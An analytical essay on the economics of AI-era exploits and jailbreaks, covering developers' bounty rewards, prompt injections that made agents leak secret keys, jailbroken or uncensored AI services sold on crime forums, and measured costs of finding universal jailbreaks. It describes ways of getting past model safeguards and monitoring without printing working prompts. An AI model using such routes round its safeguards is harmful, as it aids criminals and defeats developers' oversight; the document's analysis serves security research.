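There is some evidence that exploits now have shorter lives. Google already knew about one of the flaws XBOW found in a six-day project. TweakTown reports that, with the help of AI, Google fixed more Chrome bugs in two releases than it had in two years, including a sandbox flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years. Any government relying on that flaw would have lost it.

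How much additional fixes shorten an exploit's life depends on how many flaws remain. If Chrome has 10,000 undiscovered flaws and Google fixes 1,000 of them a year, a particular flaw has about a 10 percent chance of being fixed within a year. If there are only 2,000, the chance is 50 percent. Nobody knows the real number. Flaws found by AI are probably more likely than average to be rediscovered, because other people can use the same model.

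Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has made suspected bugs cheap to find, but that finished exploit chains remain expensive. They separate the cost of generating reports from the cost of checking them and proving that they matter. For example, suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $5 each, and an expert paid $150 an hour takes an hour to check each one. A tenth of the reports are real, and each of these takes another eight hours to assess. If a fifth of the real flaws are exploitable, each exploitable flaw costs $13,750, including $250 for the model. A free model would reduce the cost by less than 2 percent. The seller would still have to combine several flaws into a chain and make it reliable.

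Their evidence includes Mozilla's announcement that Mythos had identified 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The total is large, but it is a count of flaws, not working exploits. Two of the authors work for the security companies Bynario and Vanta, and the third is affiliated with both Bynario and University College London.

Chrome has also been much harder to exploit than less protected software. In Calif's *MAD Bugs*, Claude found a flaw in Ladybird, a new browser with few of Chrome's defenses, and wrote an exploit for it without help. Calif says this took a few hours, whereas a specialist team would need months to break into even the sandboxed part of Chrome. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude was not yet writing full exploit chains, and that a browser exploit it had written worked only with some defenses removed.

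XBOW built its chain five months later. The results below show how much the cost depends on the target and on how complete the exploit is. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | Target | Time | AI charges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchlight Cyber | WordPress | About 10 hours | $25 | Code runs on the web server |
| Hacktron | Discord's old copy of Chrome | A week | $2,283 | Exploit that needs another flaw for delivery |
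| Hacktron | Recent Chrome, using public fixes | 3 days | – | First stage of a chain |
| Calif | Chrome | 3 months, part-time | – | Chain of five flaws, $117,000 in rewards |
| XBOW | Chrome on Windows | 6 days | About $40,000 | Full chain of three flaws, $250,000 reward |

All four companies work in security and benefit from attention to their results. The charges also leave out most of the experts' time and any unreported failed attempts.

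The WordPress result is the strongest evidence of a falling price. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) compares the $25 cost of finding its exploit with a broker's list price of $500,000. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the team adapted its prompt from one that OpenAI had published for a math problem. If others can do the same, no buyer should pay $500,000 for a WordPress exploit. But Searchlight Cyber did not sell its exploit, and one success doesn't show how often spending $25 would turn up another.

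For Chrome, XBOW's result weakens the claim that chains are still expensive, but supports the claim that they still need experts. Its $40,000 cost is far below any previous estimate for a full chain, but it covered a demonstration, while Pesoli and colleagues were writing about chains that customers could use in secret. Nobody has published the cost of using AI to turn a demonstration into such a chain.

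Google's payments are a rare record of actual prices. *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that Google paid that amount in August 2025 for a single flaw that escaped Chrome's sandbox. A year later, Google paid the same amount for a full chain of three flaws. It had changed its rules in April 2026, which Pesoli and colleagues describe as a response to AI's effect on the supply of reports. The two rewards are consistent with falling prices, but Google sets its own rules, and brokers may not have lowered their prices.

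BI.ZONE reported in August 2026 that prices on criminal markets were stable. Exploits made up 13 percent of advertisements on underground forums in 2026, down from 18 percent in 2025. BI.ZONE attributed the fall to the blocking of large forums, which drove sellers into private channels, rather than to weaker demand. It said criminals still had to buy from specialists because well-known AI tools could not yet write a finished exploit.

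That explanation was already doubtful for web applications, since Searchlight Cyber had published its WordPress result the month before, though criminals may not have had the same model or the same skill in using it. The prices are also weak evidence about half-days. They are asking prices, and if the best sellers have moved to private channels, the forums no longer show what the best exploits cost. They are also weak evidence about the phone and browser chains that governments buy. BI.ZONE sells protection against the attacks it describes, and it released these figures to promote a forthcoming report.

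Shorter exploit lifetimes might affect payment terms before they affect advertised prices. Installments like Toropov's cost a seller little when exploits last for years, but much more when they last for months. If exploits are becoming half-days, sellers are probably asking for more of the money up front, and buyers are probably holding back more of it for longer.

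## What AI developers pay for a universal jailbreak

Some AI developers also pay people who find a way past a model's safeguards and report it privately, but the rewards are much smaller than the $250,000 Google paid XBOW. The highest is the $50,000 that OpenAI began offering in July 2026 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened its first such bounty on July 17, 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first contestant to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical dangers from a new chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

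The difference between the two prizes is one of the few published prices for universality. OpenAI offered two and a half times as much for answers to all ten questions from one prompt as for the same answers from several. A prompt that works on ten different questions will probably work on an eleventh, while someone with several narrower prompts may have to find a new one.

OpenAI chose who could enter the contest. It invited testers it already trusted and considered applications from other people with experience in security, chemical and biological risk, or AI red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Applicants had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan. Everyone OpenAI accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company.

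That September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes and entry conditions, but now required the winning prompt to work "without prompting moderation", presumably meaning without setting off the checks that OpenAI runs on conversations. Software makers don't pay for stealth, but here the checks are part of the defense OpenAI wants to test. An attacker would also want to avoid them, because a jailbreak that alerts the developer is unlikely to last.

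OpenAI cut the number of questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened on April 23. The program covered only GPT-5.5 inside Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. The top prize was still $25,000, although a coding application presumably has far fewer users than ChatGPT. That fits the formula, in which extra subscribers don't make a jailbreak more valuable, but OpenAI may simply have reused the figure.

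On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the GPT-5.5 bounty a permanent private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The program stopped covering GPT-5.5 after July 27. OpenAI now accepts applications at any time, but it still selects participants and requires a non-disclosure agreement.

The earlier bounties promised the top prize only to the first person to succeed. In July OpenAI offered the reward for "a universal jailbreak", with no mention of being first. If it now pays later finders too, that change matters to researchers as much as the larger sum. Someone with a 20 percent chance of finding a jailbreak, and a 50 percent chance that somebody else finds one first, could expect an average of $2,500 from the old prize and $10,000 under those terms.

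OpenAI did not say in any of these four announcements whether anyone had won.

### Anthropic's bounties and what it has paid

Anthropic had started a year earlier, in August 2024, when *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results and is named after the filters that the company trained to check users' prompts and the model's answers.

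Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would make Anthropic's model Claude, protected by prototype filters, answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded. But the filters refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical, so the result doesn't show how hard it would have been to jailbreak a product Anthropic could sell.

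In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and let the public try to break it, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it announced $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. The second prize was twice the first, a ratio close to OpenAI's.

Four participants completed the challenge in its last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid both prizes and added $25,000 for the two other winners, bringing the payout to $55,000. The 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total, so the payout averaged roughly $15 an hour.

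Anthropic pointed out two ways the test was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have watched for people who kept triggering them and then updated the filters.

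In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), published three months later, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Invited participants tried to get past filters that Anthropic had not yet released, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program closed on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4.

By March 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants receive a set of harmful questions about biology, and the reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Accepted applicants get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model, with its current filters, for testing.

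Participants in Anthropic's program also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell others that they take part, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed the weakness.

| Opened | System tested | Questions | Top reward | Disclosed payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype filters | 10 | $15,000 | None for a universal jailbreak |
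| February 2025 | Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public test | 8 | $20,000 | $55,000 to four winners |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unreleased filters | – | $25,000 | – |
| July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | – |
| September 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | – |
| By March 2026 | Anthropic: its most advanced model | – | $35,000 | – |
| April 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000 | – |
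| July 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 and, until July 27, GPT-5.5 | – | $50,000 | – |

OpenAI's top reward doubled in a year. Anthropic's more than doubled in 19 months, or about 70 percent a year. Both rose faster than brokers' advertised prices, which grew 44 percent a year, but the jailbreak figures cover only two companies and a short period. The tests also changed each time, so the companies may be paying more partly because the task got harder.

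Other large developers were slower to pay for jailbreaks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, compared seven of them. Its *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* lists DeepSeek as having no such bounty, Google's program as excluding jailbreaks, and Meta's as covering only privacy and security problems.

### Prompt injection pays less, except at Mozilla

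OpenAI and Anthropic pay less for a prompt injection against a widely used agent than for a jailbreak. Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection gains possible victims with every new deployment, so developers would pay more for the prompt injection if rewards followed the number of victims.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty that covers hostile text that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported a maximum reward of $7,500. DIGIT reported that OpenAI had paid two rewards in the first few days, averaging $500.

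Some prompt injection reports may earn more than the $7,500 limit, because OpenAI can transfer them to its ordinary security bounty. That program pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional software flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

Anthropic has paid far less in at least one case. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that hostile text could make AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, reveal secret access keys. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid him $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. GitHub paid $500, and Google's payment is not public.

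The $100 probably reflects a fixed rate rather than Anthropic's view of the danger. Anthropic's public security bounty rules, dated May 2026, set a $100 reward for reports that lead the company to update its documentation. Anthropic responded to Guan's report in November 2025 by adding to its documentation, so it may already have been using that rate.

Google's AI bug bounty program pays up to $20,000 for a flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, or up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products before it set up the program.

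SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections and jailbreaks were both out of scope for Google's rewards. But *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists harmful actions caused by prompt injection among the things Google rewards. Perhaps Google pays for a prompt injection only when it leads to stolen data or an unauthorized action.

Google also pays more for flaws in its more important products. In the post's example, a flaw in Google Search earns more than one in NotebookLM, a research assistant. More important products tend to have more users, so of all these rewards, Google's come closest to depending on the install base.

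0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for generative AI, buys reports about many companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. Under its terms, updated on October 2, 2026, a jailbreak can earn up to $5,000. A prompt injection that lets an attacker run commands through someone else's application can earn up to $15,000.

| Buyer | Top reward for a jailbreak | Reward for prompt injection |
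|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50,000, biology only | Up to $7,500 |
| Anthropic | $35,000, biology only | $100 in one known case |
| Google | None | Up to $20,000 or $30,000 for harmful results |
| 0DIN | $5,000 | Up to $15,000 |

0DIN's prices are in the opposite order from OpenAI's and Anthropic's, most likely because it is buying a different kind of jailbreak. A report to 0DIN doesn't have to involve a universal jailbreak or a weapon, and people find ordinary jailbreaks often. When several researchers report the same minor flaw, the first gets the full reward, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. 0DIN accepts only models in common use, but it lists the same price for jailbreaking a model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series as for jailbreaking IBM's much less famous Granite.

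Developers have other reasons to pay little for prompt injections. The companies that use the agents bear much of the harm, and new examples are easy to find. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable. Developers already know about the general weakness and have only partial remedies, so one more example may be worth little to them even if a criminal could do a lot of damage with it.

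### What the developers are buying

To set a reward, a developer has to decide what it gains by hearing about a jailbreak first and how much money will persuade a suitable person to look for one. It can do this without estimating what the jailbreak would be worth to a terrorist.

Suppose a disaster involving a developer's model would cost the developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and a particular jailbreak has a 1 percent chance of causing one. Learning about the jailbreak before an attacker uses it is worth up to $100,000 to the developer, if a fix removes that risk completely. But if an attacker who lost this jailbreak would have a 90 percent chance of finding a replacement, the fix is worth only $10,000. Ablon and Bogart make the same argument about fixing one software flaw among many. The attacker's willingness to pay affects the calculation only by changing the chance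 of an attack.

This calculation leaves out harm to the public that the developer would not have to pay for. If a jailbreak helped someone start an epidemic, the victims' losses would be far greater than anything they could recover from the company in court. A government that took all of those losses into account would offer a larger reward than a company considering only its own costs.

Part of the money also pays for testing. Anthropic's goals for its current program include continuously assessing its safeguards and testing whether its monitoring can detect attacks. Failed attempts help with both. In its 2024 program, Anthropic paid nobody for a universal jailbreak, but experts spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one, and Anthropic published their failures as evidence that its filters worked.

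Because of the non-disclosure agreements, someone who sells a jailbreak to Anthropic cannot show it to a future employer without permission, whereas XBOW could publicize its Chrome chain. The reward has to partly make up for this restriction.

Both developers also choose their sellers carefully. People with a record of responsible work are less likely to consider a criminal's offer, so the developer mainly has to pay them for their time and for the publicity they give up. Someone outside the program who already has a working jailbreak has less bargaining power. Anthropic invites the public to report jailbreaks by email but does not promise to pay for them.

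The focus on biology makes the reward even less useful as a guide to jailbreak prices in general. Someone who wants help with fraud has no use for answers about pathogens, and a jailbreak that produces those answers might not work on fraud requests. Anthropic's filters target particular subjects, so a jailbreak that defeats them may be worth much more to the company than one that gets past the model's ordinary refusals.

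### Are the rewards too small?

The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the existing programs "too narrow in scope and ambition". OpenAI was then offering $25,000, but only for GPT-5.5 in one application and for about three months. The post argues for permanent programs open to more people, with larger rewards for the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that guides someone without expertise through every step of making a biological weapon.

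The post also criticizes OpenAI's rule that a safety flaw must work at least half the time to qualify, because a terrorist group might need only one success. This objection is even stronger for a prompt injection against a popular agent. An attack that works 5 percent of the time on 100,000 users would harm 5,000 of them but would not meet OpenAI's standard.

When the post was written, OpenAI's safety program had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also considers that the program may have had little publicity or that OpenAI may be trying to limit its spending. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects.

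Low rewards are easier to defend if the bounty is not competing with criminals. Most people who find jailbreaks would never sell them to a weapons program or a fraud gang at any price. The post notes that many people already look for jailbreaks for fun and share them on Twitter. They need a convenient way to report what they find and perhaps some money. A developer that tried to outbid every attacker would waste most of its budget on people who would have helped for less.

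Low rewards also make sense because a developer has to pay for many flaws, as Google does with Chrome, while an attacker needs only one. A large reward might attract researchers who produce many slight variations of one method, unless the rules exclude them.

This defense works less well for the most skilled researchers, who can choose other legal work. If a researcher can earn $100 an hour elsewhere and has a one in four chance of winning $50,000, the bounty justifies at most 125 hours of work. A researcher who expects the search to take longer will work on something else. When the bounty goes unclaimed, the developer knows only that nobody found a jailbreak within about that much effort. A criminal group or government willing to spend longer might still find one.

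Whether that matters depends on how much effort real attackers put in. Having to spend 125 hours would probably deter an ordinary fraudster, but it is very little work for a state weapons program, though such a program has its own scientists and may not need a chatbot's help.

### No public price from a broker or a government

No exploit broker appears to advertise a price for a jailbreak of an AI model. The closest equivalent to an outside buyer's price list is 0DIN's. According to CyberSecTools' directory entry *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*, 0DIN turns the reports it buys into security tests and an information service for companies, which makes it a kind of reseller that serves defenders. Its terms commit it to trying to contact the developer after it agrees to a purchase, so a customer could not use it to get secret access to a model.

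A lack of advertised prices doesn't prove that nobody trades jailbreaks privately. When Charlie Miller sold his Linux exploit in 2006, brokers did not yet publish their prices, so anyone looking only for price lists would have missed that market.

But brokers advertise because they need strangers to bring them scarce goods. If a broker had customers who would pay millions for a universal jailbreak and could not find enough jailbreaks to sell, it would have a good reason to add AI models to its list. The absence of such offers is some evidence against prices as high as those for phone exploit chains. It is weaker evidence against prices of tens of thousands of dollars, which a broker could easily agree on with researchers it already knows.

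No government office is known to have published a price either, but this is even weaker evidence because agencies almost never reveal what they pay for exploits. An agency might also ask the developer for a model without safeguards instead of buying a jailbreak.

A researcher with a Chrome exploit chain can compare Google's reward with a broker's advertised price. No broker publicly advertises a price for a universal jailbreak, which probably makes it easier for OpenAI to keep its reward low, at $50,000.

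## Jailbroken AI sold on crime forums

Sellers on underground forums and the messaging app Telegram advertise AI that will help with crimes, and their prices are low. Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that a standard subscription costs $20 to $50 a month. Most sellers offer access to a model that already answers criminal requests, rather than a jailbreak by itself. Either someone has jailbroken the model or it never had safeguards.

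### Trim's scanning service

In March 2026 a new member of a Russian-language crime forum, who called himself Trim, posted a free guide to bypassing the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, follows his activity and dates the post to March 13, but Infosecurity Magazine dates it to March 31.

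The guide contained six methods, and Trim claimed that his income depended on them. He said he wanted to earn the forum's trust by sharing something useful. Another member replied with technical details that supported his claims. 0DIN lists $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak, so six accepted reports might have earned him several thousand dollars. He may have expected a good reputation on the forum to be worth more, or he may not have wanted to deal with a legitimate buyer.

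A jailbreak is useless without access to the model. Trim directed readers to a Telegram reseller who sold Claude API keys for $4. An API key lets a program use a model and identifies the account to charge. A reseller's customer doesn't have to open an account in his own name. Maor does not report how much use a $4 key allowed.

Trim, who claimed to make a living from jailbreaks, also recommended other models for requests that Claude still refused. His last resort was to rent a server for $3 an hour and run GLM-5, an open-weight model, with its refusals removed.

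On June 21 Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, which scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report in less than ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 works on the most serious flaws, GLM-5 writes the reports on how to exploit them, and 14 ordinary scanning tools do the rest. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers, linked to a public gallery of scans and asked for partners to help him make money from the tool.

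Maor describes this as a commercial platform but reports no price or paying customers. Trim was still giving the product away and looking for a way to charge for it.

If he did start charging, he would be selling scans, with the jailbreak as one component. That would suit him better than selling the instructions, because customers would never see them to pass them on, and he could change methods or models whenever Anthropic blocked one. But anyone who had read his March post could try to build a similar service, so he could charge only for the work of assembling and maintaining his.

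### What unrestricted AI costs

On August 24, 2026, the security company Sophos noticed an advertisement for Luciferus on a forum called Exploit. The seller presented the AI service as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* reports forum prices of $35, $55 and $75 a month for three levels of service. The service's own website used different names for the levels and charged $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Each website price is about 37 percent below the forum price, which looks more like a uniform discount than a different product, though Sophos had no explanation for the difference.

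The seller claimed to have his own model with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sophos researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer and got source code. They did not run it, so the test supports the claim that Luciferus answers criminal requests but does not show whether the answers are any good.

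Sellers were charging $60 to $700 for ordinary models that they presented as AI with its restrictions removed, according to a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University that CNews reported on in December 2026. The researchers examined the leaked source code of one service, which Vedomosti identifies as WormGPT. It contained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, with instructions to pretend to be an unrestricted AI. The model based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity, and the advertised port scanning and self-altering viruses did not exist.

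More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid. If each paying user paid once, at prices within the study's range, the service took in between $12,000 and $140,000. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of an earlier academic study, mentions a similar service that earned more than $28,000 in two months.

The creator of the original WormGPT closed it in August 2023, and unrelated sellers have used the name since, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). There may therefore be several services called WormGPT, which might be why a breach of "WormGPT" earlier in 2026 exposed about 19,000 users, nearly five times as many as Positive Technologies counted.

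Other sellers charge between nothing and several hundred dollars a month. Certo's *Unleashed AI* describes Venice.ai, an openly marketed service that users of hacking forums recommend to one another. It runs open-weight models and lets paying customers switch off its remaining filters. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) covers two services that criminals advertise on forums, MessiahGPT and APEX AI. APEX AI is advertised as able to plan a whole ransomware attack from the address of a target's website. The Russian magazine Хакер (2025) reported on tests of WormGPT 4 and its free rival KawaiiGPT by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* covers Xanthorox, the most expensive service in the table.

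| Service | Advertised price | Model behind it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KawaiiGPT | Free | Not stated | Хакер |
| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month | Seller claims his own, unverified | Trellix |
| Venice.ai | $18 a month | Open-weight models | Certo |
| Luciferus | $22–75 a month | Possibly Qwen | Help Net Security |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month or $220 for life | Undisclosed | Хакер |
| APEX AI | $100 a month | Undisclosed | Trellix |
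| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Seller claims his own, unverified | Trend Micro |

Skulkin knew of offers as high as $1,000 a month. Nothing in the table suggests that a higher price buys a better model, because the sellers of expensive services disclose no more than other sellers.

Resellers also offer access to mainstream models below the official price. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a reseller, CloseRouter, that charged $0.053 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for a GLM model, 95 percent less than the developer's price of $1.12. Trellix found a service called CheapAI that claimed to charge 65 percent less than official rates, and a dealer who bought stolen Claude session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. He paid $0.50 to $35 for each, depending on the type of subscription and how much of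 its allowance remained, and presumably resold them for more.

A model can still refuse requests when access is cheap. But someone who followed Trim's guide needed only the free instructions and a $4 key, so he mainly had to put in his own time.

### Why sellers charge by the month

Hacking Team's suppliers would sell an exploit exclusively to one customer for a higher price. Trim could hardly have sold exclusive access to methods he had already published, and other people also give jailbreaks away. According to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, someone posted a complete jailbreak file for Anthropic's Fable 5, with an explanation, on June 10, 2026, the day after the model's release. The poster claimed that it worked, but ZeroFox does not report testing it. A member of another forum said that Telegram channels were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply. ZeroFox found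 one person on Telegram offering jailbreaks for nearly every major model, but it found no prices.

Many people may already know a jailbreak by the time it reaches a seller. Ryan Aliapoulios of the research company Open Measures told IT Brew (*Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*) that people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on the chat service Discord and sell them on Telegram.

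Ease of copying can't be the whole explanation, since software exploits are also easy to copy, as Peter Williams's thefts from Trenchant showed. Agencies still pay extra for exclusivity because building another phone exploit chain could take months. Someone who loses an ordinary jailbreak can often find another on the same forum for free.

Buyers also have trouble judging quality. Hacking Team's specialists could test an exploit before the company paid. Skulkin says that the main customers for criminal AI are beginners who don't want to bypass safeguards or run a model themselves. Beginners would have trouble noticing that a supposedly special model is an ordinary one. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos says in Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* that scammers often target them. An analyst at the Russian security company Solar told Vedomosti that cheated customers are unlikely to complain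 to the police.

Sellers' descriptions of these services can be unreliable. The seller of Kriminal.ai, a chatbot with five paid tiers, claimed that it did not depend on jailbreaking. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that the security company ThreatDown found no proprietary model behind the website, which rented computing from the ordinary AI industry. ThreatDown linked the chatbot's main abilities to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

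Monthly payment makes these risks tolerable. A customer who finds that the service is useless, or that the developer has blocked its jailbreak, loses one month's fee. Toropov's installments protected Hacking Team in the same way, but only for the first two months. A subscriber can stop paying at any time, so the seller bears nearly all the risk of a fix. Free samples reduce the buyer's risk further. MessiahGPT allows 50 free questions, and DarkGPT, a Telegram service, allows three.

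The discounts for paying in advance suggest that these services, or their customers, don't last long. WormGPT 4 costs $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, including the source code, so lifetime access costs less than four and a half months' fees. In the formula, with a discount rate of 10 percent, a service worth $50 a month to its user and $220 in total lasts less than five months on average. At the top of the market, Skulkin's figures were $1,000 a month or $3,000 for a year. The sellers may instead be giving up most of the later payments simply to get cash quickly.

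*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored models that people had made by modifying or combining open-weight ones. One had over 19 million installs. The cost of running such a model roughly limits what sellers can charge for a subscription. At Trim's figure of $3 an hour, the $75 that Luciferus charges would rent a server for 25 hours. Someone who needs an hour a day would save money by subscribing, but if Luciferus charged $500 a month, renting would be cheaper for that person, provided they could set up the server.

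Criminals switch between models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes an attacker who gave up on a model that refused him and moved to an uncensored version, which did the task. Help Net Security reports that the company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Talk of jailbreaking grew by about three quarters and remained the biggest AI topic, but skilled members were moving toward open-weight models, which no developer can monitor or switch off.

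Open-weight models are an imperfect substitute for jailbroken closed models. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open models take 5 to 13 months to match closed ones on hacking tasks. A jailbreak of the newest closed model gives a criminal a head start of that length, which matters more for difficult work than for writing a fraudulent email. Trim's product, for example, uses Claude for the most serious flaws and GLM-5 for the reports.

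### Subscriptions and software exploits

BI.ZONE's starting price for a criminal zero-day, $50,000, is for a whole product, while the $75 price of Luciferus's top forum tier is for one customer's use for a month. Saying that $50,000 would pay for 55 years of that tier therefore exaggerates the difference. A service with 200 subscribers at $75 a month would take in $15,000 a month, and its total revenue would pass $50,000 in the fourth month.

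The operator would not be earning that money from a jailbreak, though. He would have to pay for computing and advertising, and if the service used an open-weight model, it might contain no jailbreak at all. A subscription is therefore more like renting spyware than buying an exploit, except that the operator does not have to supply and replace expensive exploits as NSO did.

Crime forums do host exclusive sales when goods are hard to replace. In May 2026, the group TeamPCP offered 450 stolen code repositories from the French AI company Mistral to a single buyer for about $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. It threatened to release everything for free if nobody bought within a week. Many sellers can produce a jailbreak, but no other seller could have written the same code.

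Even then, a buyer who had paid for exclusivity could not have counted on it. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that Mistral code on sale that September looked a lot like the material from May.

### Private sales and state buyers

Advertisements show sellers' public asking prices, but not how many people pay or what buyers pay in private. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* notes that the loudest enthusiasts and opponents lead the forum discussion, while other criminals may be testing AI quietly.

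Someone with an unusually good jailbreak has a strong reason to avoid selling it on the forums. Sophos could try Luciferus for itself, and Anthropic or OpenAI could likewise subscribe to a service that relies on a jailbreak and use it to find out what to fix. Public offers therefore probably include few of the best jailbreaks, and their prices may be a poor guide to what a reliable, secret one would sell for.

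State buyers are even harder to observe. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that developed an AI-assisted system for rebuilding its hacking tools whenever security products detected them. When an operation does its own development, there is no sale and so no price to record. An agency that does buy a jailbreak is more likely to buy it from a contractor it knows than from an anonymous forum account.

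Forum sellers also mainly offer help with hacking and fraud, while OpenAI and Anthropic offer their largest rewards for jailbreaks in biology. MessiahGPT's advertisement lists chemical and explosive synthesis among its uses, but Trellix could not verify what the model can do. A criminal loses a few minutes if he gets a wrong answer about a phishing email, but someone making a weapon might not discover a mistake until much later. The weapon maker would therefore have good reason to pay for a more capable model than a beginner's subscription is likely to provide.

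## What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

Forum subscriptions and developers' rewards show what people charge or offer for jailbreaks, but not how much it costs to find one. That cost matters because a buyer who can find a jailbreak for $300 has no reason to pay somebody else $30,000. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated the cost for four leading AI models.

### How FAR.AI measured the cost

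*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,500 attacks each. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from a set of mostly public techniques, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from the same set.

The researchers tested the attacks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if the model gave detailed, relevant help with at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one domain. To save money, they tried each attack on eight requests per domain first and ran the full set only on attacks that kept passing.

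This standard is lower than the one in OpenAI's biology bounties, which require an answer to every question. If attempts are independent, an attack that works on 75 percent of requests has a 24 percent chance of getting five answers out of five. A jailbreak good enough for the bounties would therefore usually cost more to find.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of each, random search |
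|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. Someone with that experience would usually need only one or two tries to find such an attack.

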